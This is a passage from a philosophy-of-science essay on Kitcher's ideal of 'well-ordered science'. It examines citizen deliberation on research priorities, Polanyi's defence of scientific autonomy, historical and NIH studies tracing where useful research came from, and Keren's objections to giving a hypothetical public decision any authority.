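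These checks help people decide whom to believe about a fact, which is the problem Irzık and Kurtulmus address. They are less useful for setting priorities, because prizes and the respect of colleagues identify the leaders of established fields, who have reason to think established questions important. A panel on priorities also needs tutors from competing fields who answer one another in front of the citizens. Deliberative polls already do something similar by having participants question a panel of experts with different views.

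### Kitcher's citizen groups

In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), Kitcher proposes that small, representative groups of citizens be "led behind the scenes" of science. Scientists would tutor the citizens, who would then explain to their communities what they had learned and report back on the reaction. People who distrust scientists might trust a neighbour who had seen the work up close. Kitcher adds that these groups might arbitrate some difficult questions of science policy.

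Kitcher adapts the deliberative poll. As Irzık and Kurtulmus describe his version, experts first present a scientific consensus and the research behind it to a group of citizens, who then hear challenges to that consensus. The scientists reply, and the citizens keep questioning them until every doubt is resolved. The citizens then report a unanimous verdict in favour of the consensus.

This is a way to check whether a scientific conclusion deserves belief. It has no stage for comparing malaria with dementia, and requiring unanimity on that comparison would be strange, because well-informed people can weigh the two differently without anyone being mistaken. In a review of the book, *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, the philosopher Henry Richardson complains that the groups would serve mainly as "informational liaisons or occasional arbiters". He thinks citizens can deliberate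 about society's goals only if they have the power to decide important matters. The complaint is fair. Kitcher wants to consult citizens because they know their own needs best, and groups that mostly pass information from scientists to the public would make little use of that knowledge.

### Teaching the history of a question

Durán and Pirtle (2020), in *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment*, address the problem of priorities more directly. They propose teaching citizens how a research question came to seem important, giving this precedence over technical detail. The idea comes from Kitcher's significance graphs. A citizen does not need orbital mechanics to understand why people have wanted to send astronauts to Mars, and the history of that goal shows which values are at stake. Durán and Pirtle would count participants as tutored once they feel able to deliberate.

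That test is too easy to pass, because people who had heard a one-sided history would feel just as ready as people who had heard a fair one. A history of significant questions also contains little about the questions that never attracted interest, where neglected groups are most likely to lose out.

Durán and Pirtle apply their standard to a public forum on space exploration that NASA and a network called Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology held in Arizona and Boston in 2014. Pirtle was one of the NASA staff who worked on it. The organisers filled 183 places from several hundred applicants, matching each state's demographics, and seated people in groups of six to eight with a facilitator. In the final hour the groups compared three strategies for Mars: keeping astronauts in orbit while robots explored the surface, landing a crew for a short visit, or working towards a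 permanent settlement.

Durán and Pirtle examined transcripts covering more than 40 participants and listed 45 separate debates. Fifteen were about values, such as how much risk to astronauts is acceptable, eighteen were about facts, and twelve were about both. Only four of the 45 ended in a decision. At one table, a participant suspected that the organisers had left out the cost of the mission because it was embarrassingly large.

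The transcripts show ordinary people arguing sensibly about what exploration is for. But facts mattered in two thirds of the debates, so history alone would not have been enough, and a cost estimate might have helped as much. The forum was also only about Mars, so nobody had to decide whether the money would do more good in another field, which is the harder kind of choice that a research agenda requires.

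### How people judge proposals without tutoring

In *When Citizens Judge Science*, Franzoni, Sauermann and Di Marco tested lay judgement on real proposals. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and collected 2,350 usable evaluations of four projects that were seeking crowdfunding. The projects dealt with sexual orientation and pay gaps, conflict between people and otters in Florida, drugs for Covid-19, and bacterial DNA as a possible trigger of Alzheimer's disease. Evaluators read a proposal and scored its social impact, its scientific merit and the team's capabilities from 1 to 5. They then said whether it deserved funding and chose whether to keep a small bonus or donate it to the project.

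When evaluators explained their scores for social impact, 75% gave reasons that the researchers classed as impact, mostly the importance of the problem. Only 19% mentioned scientific merit and 1% the team. Franzoni and colleagues conclude that citizens focus on the problem and pay little attention to whether the project can solve it. But the 75% includes answers about whether the research could succeed, which made up 13% of all responses, so citizens paid slightly more attention to this than the conclusion suggests. Evaluators' scores for scientific merit also predicted their funding recommendations more strongly than their scores for social impact did.

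However, the evaluators did not combine the scores as Kitcher's arbitrator would. The arbitrator would give little weight to a problem's importance if the project was unlikely to solve it. The evaluators' support rose with the social impact score by about the same amount whether they rated the science and the team highly or poorly. Merit and capability are only rough proxies for the chance of success, but the pattern favours Kitcher's division of labour. Citizens can say how much a problem matters, and somebody else can combine their weights with the experts' estimates.

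Evaluators in the study who had personal experience of a problem, such as knowing someone with Alzheimer's, were more likely to support research on it, but they did not score the project significantly higher for social impact. Organisers may therefore get a less self-interested answer by asking how much a project would benefit society than by asking whether to fund it.

The study appeared in Research Policy in 2025. According to a press release from ESMT Berlin (2025), the business school where Sauermann works, income and education can shape citizens' judgements when support costs them money. Richer and better-educated evaluators were more likely to donate, but no more likely to recommend funding.

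The evaluators had no tutoring or discussion, so the study describes the preferences that Kitcher's procedure would start from but can't show how tutoring would affect them. Experts didn't rate the same four proposals, so nobody can say whether the citizens chose worse than experts would have.

### Lay members in funding decisions

*The Economic Research Rescue Fund* (Social Science Research Council, 2026) describes a recent American experiment that gave lay people a role in real grant-making. After the National Science Foundation abruptly paused or ended many grants, the council, a non-profit organisation, recruited nine people from journalism, education, public service and business to assess eleven economics projects that had lost their funding. None was an economist, though all had some professional contact with economics. Each scored some of the projects online for benefit to society,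 creativity, and the strength of the team and its institution. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation then chose eight projects to fund, with grants of $25,000 to $250,000 on offer.

Every project had already passed expert review, so the panel could concentrate on public benefit. That is close to the division of labour Kitcher wants, and the experiment shows that a funder can organise it within six months. But it is poor evidence that the panel judged well, because the panel rejected only three of the eleven projects and SSRC reports no comparison with what a panel of economists would have chosen.

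Medical charities regularly use lay review. *Incorporating community perspective in research funding* describes a committee at America's National Multiple Sclerosis Society that considers how relevant each grant application is to people affected by the disease. Members score the applications separately, withdraw from any discussion in which they have a conflict of interest, and then sort the applications into three groups by consensus. Their task does not include judging whether multiple sclerosis deserves more research than another disease.

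Funders could learn more about how lay and academic judgments differ by having both kinds of reviewer score the same applications. *Time, trust, and relationships* (2025) describes a grant programme for partnerships between researchers and communities in which one lay and one academic reviewer used the same nine-point scale. But the programme received only seven applications, too few to show whether the two groups generally score differently. *Conducting Patient-Oriented Research in Pediatric Populations*, a 2024 review, found little published work on how to involve patients in judging grants.

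Some governments have also invited the public to propose research questions, a task on which lay people and scientists have been compared more directly. In *Crowdsourcing research questions in science*, Beck and colleagues asked professional scientists to rate medical research questions from the public and from researchers. The average question from the public was less novel and had less potential scientific impact, but its potential practical impact was comparable. Once the researchers selected the better contributions, the public's questions outperformed the professionals'. The average results fit the division of labour too, since novelty depends on knowing what scientists have already done, although thinking of a good question is a different skill from ranking other people's.

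### Domination and polarisation

Citizens who judge well individually might still judge badly as a group. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) warned that discussion can push groups towards extremes, partly because members stop mentioning information that contradicts the emerging consensus. Confident, educated or wealthy members may also dominate the discussion. King and colleagues add that people in political debates often struggle to treat opposing views as a possible source of knowledge, and they expect the same difficulty when citizens deliberate about science.

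Twenty-one deliberative polls in Britain, the United States and several other places gave more encouraging results. They involved 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group's discussion of each issue separately gives 2,601 cases. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45% of these cases, so they became more moderate slightly more often than they polarised. They moved towards the initial views of their male, richer or better-educated members in less than half of the cases. Opinions within a group converged in about 60% of cases, but usually by very little. Participants did change their minds, with opinions shifting on average by about a fifth of the scale.

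Good organisation probably explains much of this. The polls mixed people from different backgrounds, gave them balanced information and provided moderators. Participants also recorded their final opinions privately and did not have to agree. Kitcher's deliberators, by contrast, look for a list that everyone can accept, and his citizen groups work towards a unanimous verdict. Asking for agreement may bring back the pressure to conform that the polls avoided. A panel on research priorities could reduce that pressure by collecting each member's weights privately after the discussion and averaging them.

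The polls covered public policy, from crime to health care, and participants did not have to divide a research budget. The polls also measured how participants influenced one another, which would not reveal a tutor's influence. If every group read the same slanted briefing, they might all shift in the same direction with no sign of domination within any group. Tests of knowledge would not expose the problem either, because people can learn many true facts from a biased selection. Organisers could look for it by randomly assigning similar panels to different tutors and comparing the panels' priorities. If these were much the same, the members would be doing more than repeating what they had heard.

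## Expert forecasts and discoveries nobody foresees

To rank research projects, Kitcher's arbitrator needs an estimate of how likely each one is to deliver something the citizens want. For a vaccine already in trials, experts can base the estimate on the record of earlier vaccines. They have much less evidence for a search that may find nothing, or may find something nobody was looking for. Kitcher concedes in *Organizing Inquiry* that people might need to know most of what they hope research will reveal before they can reliably estimate how likely different methods are to succeed. Discoveries also change which questions seem important, so a society may come to judge its past choices by standards it did not have when it made them.

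Some defenders of scientific autonomy go further and argue that nobody can forecast the largest benefits of science, so anyone who selects projects by their expected benefits will miss them. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the best-known version of this objection.

### Polanyi's republic of science

In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as they can. If an organiser divides the pieces among the helpers and has them work separately, they get almost nowhere, because few of any one person's pieces fit together. Giving everyone a full set is only slightly better. The fastest method is to let them all work on one puzzle in sight of one another, so that they can see what each new piece makes possible and whoever is best placed can take the next step. If one person directs every move, the group can achieve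 little more than that person could alone.

Scientists coordinate in the same way by reading one another's results. Each looks for a problem hard enough to use their abilities fully but not so hard that it wastes them. They judge its importance by their profession's standards, by which good work is plausible, accurate, surprising, important to wider theory and about something interesting. Nobody can apply these standards to all of science, but each scientist can judge the neighbouring fields. Polanyi thinks that these overlapping judgements add up to a common standard from astronomy to medicine, and that funders should follow it by moving money from fields where good work has become rare to those where it is flourishing.

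On this account, outside direction harms science because scientists who choose problems for their social usefulness stop responding to the openings their colleagues have created. A planner can't make up for the loss, since nobody knows in advance what the research will reveal. In January 1945, a BBC programme asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. Einstein could not have foreseen this forty years earlier, when a bomb still depended on a dozen or more major discoveries that had yet to be made. Polanyi calls practical benefits "doubly unpredictable", because they are by-products of advances that are themselves unpredictable.

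Polanyi also had some experience of planning. In 1945, the committee that distributed grants to British universities asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to compile the one for chemistry and thought it vague and trivial. The society sent its recommendations to the universities a year later, with almost no effect. Polanyi concluded from this that a central authority can't do much better than scientists adjusting to one another. But a single advisory exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and this one didn't test public priorities, because scientists wrote the lists.

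The jigsaw comparison also assumes that the helpers have agreed which puzzle to complete. Kitcher accepts that scientists can coordinate without a planner once they have a goal. He imagines chemists competing to find the structure of an important molecule, using either a safe method or a risky one. If too many choose the safe method, an ambitious chemist has a better chance of the prize with the risky one, so rivalry spreads them across both. But rivalry can't settle whether the molecule matters more than a malaria vaccine. Polanyi would answer that his common standard does compare fields, but it compares them by scientific merit and gives no weight to how many people a disease kills.

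The case against public priorities combines three claims, each of which needs its own support: the payoffs of research are unpredictable, scientists produce more of them when they freely choose what to study, and the public should therefore not set priorities.

### How unpredictable research is

The story about relativity shows that nobody could have named a particular application decades ahead, but not that all research is equally unpredictable. Polanyi sets aside the vast amount of work in industrial and government laboratories, where people aim at practical results and often get them. A funder can also expect useful results without being able to say what they will be, much as an insurer can set premiums without knowing whose house will burn down. Bush's case for basic research relied on the same idea. An estimate for a whole field is less than Kitcher's arbitrator wants, but it still gives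 some guidance on how to divide a budget.

If nobody, including scientists, could predict the payoffs of research, citizens would have no reason to choose projects by their expected benefits. But scientists would have no better claim to choose, and a lottery among competent proposals would work as well. The case for autonomy therefore depends on the claim that letting scientists choose freely produces more payoffs, even if nobody can tell beforehand what they will be.

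### Whether free choice produces more surprises

Bedessem and Ruphy (2016), in *Serendipity*, challenge this claim. They first distinguish two meanings of unpredictability. Sometimes a theory has a use that nobody foresaw, as quantum physics did in the laser. At other times, researchers come across a result that their framework can't explain, and it opens a new line of inquiry. For example, in the 1960s, scientists studying how electric fields affect bacteria noticed that the cells had stopped dividing. Platinum from an electrode had formed a compound, cisplatin, which proved effective against tumour cells.

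Bedessem and Ruphy focus on surprises like cisplatin and identify two conditions that make them rarer. One is a tightly controlled experiment, because a researcher who isolates a phenomenon also shuts out unknown causes that might have produced a surprise. The other is a theory of very wide scope. Researchers who share such a theory tend to run similar experiments, and when they get an odd result, they usually adjust the theory rather than give it up, because it explains so much else.

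Bedessem and Ruphy think that both conditions are more typical of curiosity-driven science. Physicists had predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 and built elaborate equipment to find it, so its discovery in 2012 was not very surprising. Applied researchers more often have to intervene in something they only partly understand. For example, some of them developed cancer drugs to block a protein that helps tumours grow blood vessels, without knowing everything else the protein did. Clinical tests revealed that one of these drugs could stimulate tumour growth, which led to new fundamental research on the protein.

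The argument rests on plausible mechanisms and selected examples, so it can't establish that applied science produces more surprises overall. Bedessem and Ruphy illustrate the effect of a broad theory with the idea that mutations cause cancer, which led researchers to run standardised searches for mutations and explain away awkward findings. But they also call biomedicine a typical applied field, so the example doesn't fit the division between pure and applied science. The trouble in that case seems to have been uniform thinking, which can occur whoever sets the goals. They also overlook that an odd result is easier to recognise in a controlled experiment, where the researcher has ruled out the ordinary causes, than in a sick patient, where many things might explain it.

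### Tracing inventions back to research

Two American studies of the 1960s tried to settle the matter by counting. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) covered twenty military systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a cargo aircraft. Teams of specialists compared each system with its predecessor, identified the new technology and traced it back to "events", each consisting of a novel idea and the work that tested it. The teams had about three months for each system and found 710 events.

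Most of this work had a practical aim from the start. A specific requirement of a weapon system prompted 61% of the events, and over 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Results of basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, while some results of undirected research took twenty or more.

Only a handful of the events came from basic science. But the teams counted only contributions made since the Second World War, so they missed older research that had taken decades to be applied. Counting events also treats them as equally important, even though one of the handful was the transistor (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019). The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself doubted that anyone could have invented the transistor without understanding wave mechanics.

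*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) gives almost the opposite picture. Its researchers studied five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic ferrites used in computer memory, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapming molecules in a frozen gas. They traced events as far back as the 1850s and classed about 70% of them as research with no practical mission. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 70% of this research was done at least twenty years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented research. A study that looked back only twenty years would therefore have missed most of the research with no practical mission.

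The two results are compatible. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine notes that Hindsight mostly concerned improvements to established kinds of weapon, while TRACES included wholly new devices. A society that wants to improve its existing technology may need a different mix of research from one that wants new kinds of technology.

Neither study can show that free choice produces more payoffs for the same money. Both started from successes and worked backwards, so they did not count the undirected projects that led nowhere or the directed projects that failed. The stories celebrated by the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for odd-sounding research that later proved valuable, also leave out these failures.

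Hindsight did, however, find at least three systems that went into development on an assurance that the necessary knowledge already existed, when it did not. One was the Lance missile, for which about 41% of the events occurred after development had begun. Engineers' forecasts had been too optimistic even for work with a fixed goal and a short deadline.

The teams also found that many important scientific contributions came from researchers who were not among the recognised experts. In the cases they examined, a researcher's peers disagreed about the merit of an approach, and the researcher left the group and found funding elsewhere. This is a problem for Kitcher's chains of deference, which would have led citizens to the peers. It is equally a problem for Polanyi, who wants funders to follow scientific opinion, though he accepts that it will sometimes suppress original work. The Hindsight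 report recommends keeping several sources of funding for every field.

### Counting forward from grants

Researchers can now start from grants instead of successes, because databases link grants to papers and papers to patents. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) followed 27 years of NIH grants. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced a paper that a later patent cited. Basic and applied grants did not differ systematically in how likely patents were to cite them. This is a fairer test than either 1960s study because it includes grants that led to nothing, and its result favours neither side. Its measure of success is crude, though, since a patent may cite a paper that contributed little to the invention, and many patented inventions never help a patient.

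Drugs are closer to what citizens want. In *Contribution of NIH Funding to New Drug Approvals 2010–2016*, Galkina Cleary and colleagues (2018) found that NIH-funded research contributed to the science behind all 210 new drugs approved in the United States in those years. More than 90% of the funding went to research on the drugs' biological targets rather than on the drugs themselves. Drug companies evidently draw heavily on basic research, but this study, like TRACES, started with successes.

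In *What If NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025), Azoulay, Clancy and colleagues used the priority NIH gave each grant to identify those that would not have been funded under a smaller budget. More than half of the drugs they examined, all approved since 2000, had patents citing research from those grants, so reviewers' rankings did not neatly separate useful research from the rest. The drugs might still have existed without the grants, since other scientists could have made the same discoveries. Also, a patent that cites many papers will easily include one from a low-ranked grant.

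All three studies describe a mixed system. NIH scientists mostly propose their own projects, but the agency's purpose is to improve health, and many of its institutes specialise in particular diseases. The results therefore provide little evidence of how Polanyi's republic would perform with no public purpose.

### Setting aims without planning every step

Even if free inquiry did produce more payoffs, the public could still have a say in priorities. Bedessem and Ruphy distinguish choosing the aims of research from being free to change course. Citizens could decide to spend more on cancer research and let scientists choose their approach, then change it if they find a better one. Conversely, scientists who choose their own aims may still have to plan every step in advance. The discoverers of cisplatin needed freedom to follow up an odd result, and would have needed it just as much if a panel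 of citizens had chosen their original topic. *Scientific autonomy and the unpredictability of scientific inquiry* (2019), the published version of the argument, therefore calls for less debate about who controls the agenda and more about how to organise science flexibly.

Many of the weapons studied in Hindsight relied on four groups of scientific advances, including inertial guidance and the science behind transistor technology. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew exactly which problems the engineers faced.

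Aims and methods can still conflict. A team paid to study blindness may find a clue about bacteria and want to pursue that instead. If funders always allow this, citizens' priorities will gradually stop affecting what scientists do, but if they never allow it, society will lose discoveries like cisplatin. A workable compromise would let researchers follow a surprise for the length of a grant and reconsider the aims when the next budget is due.

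Kitcher answers the objection by arguing that informed citizens would choose to fund curiosity-driven work. He expects that, after tutoring, they would include questions they simply want answered among their priorities, and long-term benefits as well as quick ones. Polanyi was similarly confident in the public. He had seen how much excitement new theories in astronomy caused in the newspapers, and he saw no reason why voters should be less willing to pay for exploration than the private donors who once supported universities. If he was right about voters, he had less reason to fear giving them a say in the research agenda.

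Citizens might also support exploration for its eventual uses. Kaaronen (2018), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Scientific Inquiry*, defends Polanyi by describing science as a self-organising system that must search for new information as well as exploit what it already has. Deliberators who understood this could set money aside for this search.

### Curiosity and the budget for basic research

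It is harder to say which exploratory projects they would choose. Simon, the philosopher who disagreed with Magnus about significance graphs, worries that well-ordered science would have excluded pioneers whose questions interested few people at the time. Magnus offers the example of Gregor Mendel, whose experiments on heredity in peas went largely unrecognised until after his death. Nineteenth-century deliberators would not have put these experiments on the agenda, and deliberators who already understood the relevance of peas to heredity would have had no reason to pay for them.

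Magnus considers a more modest answer, in which tutors would warn the deliberators to expect surprises and the deliberators would fund some long shots. Kitcher's procedure allows this but doesn't help them decide which long shots to fund.

The deliberators Kitcher imagines might choose the questions that make them most curious, but Magnus argues that curiosity is too changeable for this. Someone who eats bananas and hears about banana blight will probably come to care about it, however the tutor presents it. Whether they become curious about distant galaxies may depend on what they heard just before, or on whether the lesson came before or after lunch. Because the deliberation is imaginary, nothing fixes the order or timing of the lessons, and there may be no fact about which of these questions people would choose. The ideal therefore yields no precise agenda for basic research and can't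 specify, for example, how much to spend on space exploration and how much on particle physics.

Magnus sees two ways for Kitcher to respond. Kitcher could remove curiosity from the ideal and apply it only to research with practical aims, leaving basic research free. That would concede much of what Polanyi wanted, but somebody would still have to decide how much money basic research should get. Alternatively, he could treat the ideal as a guide for criticism. Critics could then use it to condemn an agenda that neglected a severe illness affecting many people in favor of a mild one affecting a few, even though it would not prescribe an exact allocation.

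The second response is better, and Magnus may exaggerate how much curiosity differs from other concerns. A skilful speaker can also change how much people care about malaria or dementia. If many groups heard about the same subjects in different orders, their average interest in astronomy might be fairly stable, even if individuals varied widely. That would give a funder a rough range for the astronomy budget.

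### Ranking projects with uncertain odds

The invented choice among malaria, dementia and dark matter used a single probability for each project. Suppose the experts instead put the chance of finding the nature of dark matter anywhere between 0.05 and 0.5. With a weight of 30 points, the project's expected value ranges from 1.5 to 15, compared with 6 for the dementia treatment. The malaria vaccine is still chosen, with 24, but the rule doesn't determine which project should join it. The dark matter project beats the dementia treatment only if its chance of success is above 0.2, and the experts' range includes values well above and below that.

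If most of the recognised experts put the chance above 0.2, Kitcher's arbitrator would fund dark matter. If they would not commit themselves, the deliberators would have to vote. They have already said how much they want each result, so they would be voting on how much risk to accept. Deliberators who compared the worst cases would choose dementia, because its score of 6 is higher than dark matter's 1.5. Those who took the middle of the range, 0.275, would give dark matter a score of 8.25 and choose it. Kitcher does not say which attitude to risk is right.

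Magnus's problem adds to the uncertainty. Even if the experts agreed on a chance of 0.3, dark matter would need more than 20 points to beat dementia's score of 6, and an inspiring tutor could easily raise its points from 15 to 30.

The sum also leaves out discoveries that nobody put on the list. The experts could add an entry for unforeseen benefits, but a small guess might then decide the ranking. An extra 5 for dark matter would raise its worst case to 6.5, enough to rank it above dementia research if that received no similar addition. No tracing study offers a sound basis for such a figure. Deliberators would do better to decide directly what share of the budget to risk on long shots, and then let scientists with different ideas compete for it.

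## Why a hypothetical decision should bind anyone

When a city votes to build a library, the people who voted against it have to pay their share. Most of them accept this because they had a say and can try to reverse the decision at the next election. Nobody has a say in Kitcher's procedure, because the discussion never takes place. If ideal deliberators would move money from dementia research to malaria research, a health minister could reasonably ask why that hypothetical choice should count against what citizens actually want.

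Kitcher uses the deliberators' decision as a standard for judging research agendas, and does not claim that anyone has to obey it. But a standard also needs a justification, or the minister could reasonably ignore it. Kitcher gave one justification in 2001 and a different one in 2011.

### Kitcher's two justifications

In *Organizing Inquiry*, Kitcher sketches what an objective standard would involve. Suppose it is good for people to develop their talents and to be free to pursue their own goals. Someone would have to work out how valuable each person's life is at each stage, given their freedoms and resources, and combine these into a value for the whole life. They would then add up the values of everyone's lives and subtract something for inequality. The best way to organise research would be the one with the highest expected total. Kitcher doubts that anyone can define welfare objectively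 or add it up in this way.

He therefore limits the question to societies that already honour democratic ideals, and takes those ideals for granted. Their members don't need to agree on a theory of the good, because they already accept democracy as a way of settling disagreements. He does not claim that this is the only possible answer, or even the best one.

By 2011 Kitcher no longer took democracy for granted. In his new argument, as Mattarollo (2022) reconstructs it in *¿Tomando seriamente a Dewey?*, ethics is a kind of social technology that people use to solve problems. Kitcher rejects the idea of moral truth independent of human beings, and counts a value judgement as sound if his ideal conversation among all human beings would endorse it. He applies the same test to the goals of science because they rest on value judgements.

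Kitcher also thinks democracy is worth having for its basic ideals of freedom and equality in freedom, which means that everyone has worthwhile ways of life open to them. Citizens advance these ideals by taking part, through elections and laws, in decisions that affect them. He thinks democracy has succeeded mainly by protecting people from oppressors they can identify. It does less well when a harm has many causes and nobody is obviously to blame. Neglect of a disease is often a harm of this kind, and voters can't correct it by removing an official if no official decided on it. This is a reason to want some standard for research besides election results.

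### Valuing democracy and applying it to science

The philosopher Arnon Keren, a former doctoral student of Kitcher's, agrees that society needs a standard for judging research agendas. But in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, Keren (2013) argues that ideal deliberation is the wrong one. Kitcher had argued that truth doesn't have to be the goal of science just because everyone values it. Keren applies the same reasoning to democracy, arguing that its universal appeal doesn't mean democratic procedures must set the goals of science. Democratic countries don't decide criminal trials by public vote, for example, and few people think they should.

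The 2001 shortcut therefore fails. People who all believe in democracy can still disagree about which decisions it should cover, so their shared belief can't show that it should cover research. Kitcher needs to say why democracy is valuable and show that the same reasons apply to an imagined vote on science.

Some of those reasons concern the effects of democracy. John Stuart Mill argued that taking part in public decisions improves people's characters, but nobody takes part in a hypothetical decision, so it can't have this effect. Other philosophers argue that democracies make better decisions. One argument for this uses Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to a choice between a right and a wrong answer. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time,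 the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. An agency can imagine voters who meet the theorem's conditions, but it still has to guess how they would vote, and the theorem doesn't make that guess more accurate.

Keren thinks the point applies to arguments from good effects in general. If officials could get the benefits of democracy by considering what an ideal public would decide, a country could abolish elections and avoid their drawbacks. Defenders of elections must therefore believe that the benefits depend on actual voting.

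As a general argument, this overlooks that elections also let people get rid of bad rulers. Someone could think elections indispensable for that reason and still judge the research budget by an imagined discussion. But Keren is right that Kitcher can't use the usual arguments about the benefits of taking part, because nobody takes part in an imagined discussion.

### Equality and private property

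Keren uses the example of private property to argue that equality need not bind people to the ideal deliberators' choices, although it looks like a better foundation because Kitcher gives everyone's viewpoint a place in the deliberation. If people have equal rights, including a right to property, then within limits each person decides how to use what they own. Some will spend it, as equality allows, on research that the ideal deliberators would not have chosen.

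The example shows who has the right to decide, but not that they decide well. A millionaire may have every right to fund research on baldness, and other people can still think malaria would have been a better choice. Kitcher's standard is meant for judgements of that kind. The example also has little force when applied to government spending, where many disputes about research priorities arise.

Keren also considers research with no foreseeable practical use. Suppose two agendas differ only in which questions about distant galaxies they put first. The choice will matter much more to the astronomers who have spent their careers on these questions than to most other people. A utilitarian, who wants to maximise total well-being, would therefore give the astronomers more say. Kitcher's procedure can partly allow for this because the deliberators record how strongly they want each outcome, but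 it can't if they have to settle the matter by majority vote.

His most general argument distinguishes equality in what people receive from equality in political power. What the ideal deliberators choose depends on what people in their community happen to want, so their choice may not give everyone a fair share. Equal power doesn't lead to Kitcher's standard either. Citizens with equal power might adopt a rule, such as funding research on each disease in proportion to the suffering it causes. They would then judge the agenda by that rule, without asking what ideal deliberators would say about each project.

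Keren uses the same reasoning against Kitcher's 2011 justification. Suppose Kitcher is right that an ideal conversation determines which ethical principles are correct, and suppose it would endorse utilitarianism. Utilitarianism might then favour giving private donors extra influence over research if that encouraged them to fund useful work. A person could therefore accept Kitcher's whole theory of ethics and still reject his way of setting the research agenda.

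Keren has found a real gap in Kitcher's argument, although Kitcher could narrow it. A utilitarian who wants to compare a treatment for arthritis with knowledge of the early universe needs to know how much each is worth to people, and Kitcher's deliberators are meant to supply those weights. Where the agreed principles don't settle a choice, continuing the conversation is a reasonable way to settle it. But Kitcher would have to show that the principles do leave these choices unsettled.

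### The comparison with an incapacitated patient

In medicine, a hypothetical decision can bind people. When a patient cannot decide about treatment, whoever decides for them is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen if competent. This can override the patient's interests. If doctors are certain that an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would have refused a blood transfusion, they should not give one, even if it is clearly the best treatment.

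In *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent* (2015), Keren asks whether the public is in a similar position. The public is too poorly informed to decide soundly on many scientific questions, but it could still have a right to the decision it would have made if it were well informed. The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, compares the informed opinion of a poll's participants with a patient's informed consent. Keren says Fishkin is not always clear about how much authority this comparison gives the poll's result.

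Keren rejects the comparison because a patient who refuses a transfusion sacrifices their interests to their own values, while a society that follows the hypothetical wishes of a majority may sacrifice some people's interests to other people's values. Society can't tell patients that cutting funding for research on their disease respects their right to run their own lives.

The other difficulty is that a group's majority opinions may contradict one another, even when each member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three deliberators consider whether malaria should get the largest share of a medical research budget:

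| | Malaria causes the most suffering | The disease that causes the most suffering should get the largest share | Malaria should get the largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberator B | Yes | No | No |
| Deliberator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. An agency that gave malaria a smaller share would follow the majority's decision but violate the majority's principles. It couldn't claim to act on the community's values in the way a family can claim to act on a patient's.

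Both difficulties also arise in real elections, which do have authority. Keren replies that elections have authority because people actually voted. He cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". A woman who would have signed a lease last year, if anyone had offered it, owes no rent. The fact that she would have signed is at most evidence that the lease was a good one. The incapacitated patient is different because the family infers the decision from beliefs the patient really held. During the discussion, participants in a deliberative poll may form new opinions that most of the public has never held.

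This argument settles whether a hypothetical decision has authority. It counts more against Fishkin's comparison than against anything Kitcher wrote, but it limits how officials may use Kitcher's ideal. An agency can't justify an unpopular budget by saying that the public would have agreed to it if better informed. It has to present the reasons that would have persuaded people, so that they can judge for themselves.

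### Longino's question and Kitcher's reply

In *Science and the Common Good* (2002), Longino reviewed Kitcher's 2001 book sympathetically but pressed him on how his ideal applied to science as it is. Companies were paying for a growing share of research, and she asked on what grounds well-ordered science could cover their work.

Kitcher (2002), in *Reply to Helen Longino*, distinguishes an ideal from a procedure for working towards it. He thinks Longino sees the difference, but other readers had often missed it. He says he lacks the extensive knowledge of how institutions behave that is needed to find a way to the ideal, and he invites social scientists to help. He calls Longino's question about companies "somewhat peculiar" and says that anyone who accepts the ideal should resist the privatisation of research. Markets, he argues, respond to the untutored preferences of the rich and powerful,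 so more is invested in stopping hair loss than in finding a vaccine for tuberculosis.

The distinction is sound, since people can know their goal before they know how to reach it. But it doesn't fully answer Longino, who had asked about grounds. Kitcher explains why he thinks companies study the wrong things, but not what entitles a society to redirect their money, and Keren's point about property has some force there.

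In 2011, Kitcher added that an ideal is meaningful only if people can imagine a path towards it, and that without one, attempts at improvement would be "leaps in the dark". Larroulet Philippi answers with an argument from the economist Amartya Sen. People can tell that reducing discrimination against women makes a society more just without knowing what a perfectly just society would look like. Even if they knew, they might not be able to tell how far their own society was from it. Similarly, a funder can see that reviving a neglected tuberculosis programme would be an improvement without knowing the ideal budget for every field. Kitcher's ideal may still be useful if somebody can work out which priorities it implies, but reformers can make many improvements without it.

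Kitcher thought his most significant disagreement with Longino was over whether the sciences can offer several adequate accounts of the same thing that contradict one another. Longino believes they can. Kitcher accepts that scientists often hold conflicting theories, as when Niels Bohr's model of the atom contradicted the theory of electromagnetism, but he insists that accurate accounts never conflict. If Longino is right, two groups of deliberators could learn different accounts of a field and choose different agendas without either group being misinformed.

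### Jamieson's dilemma

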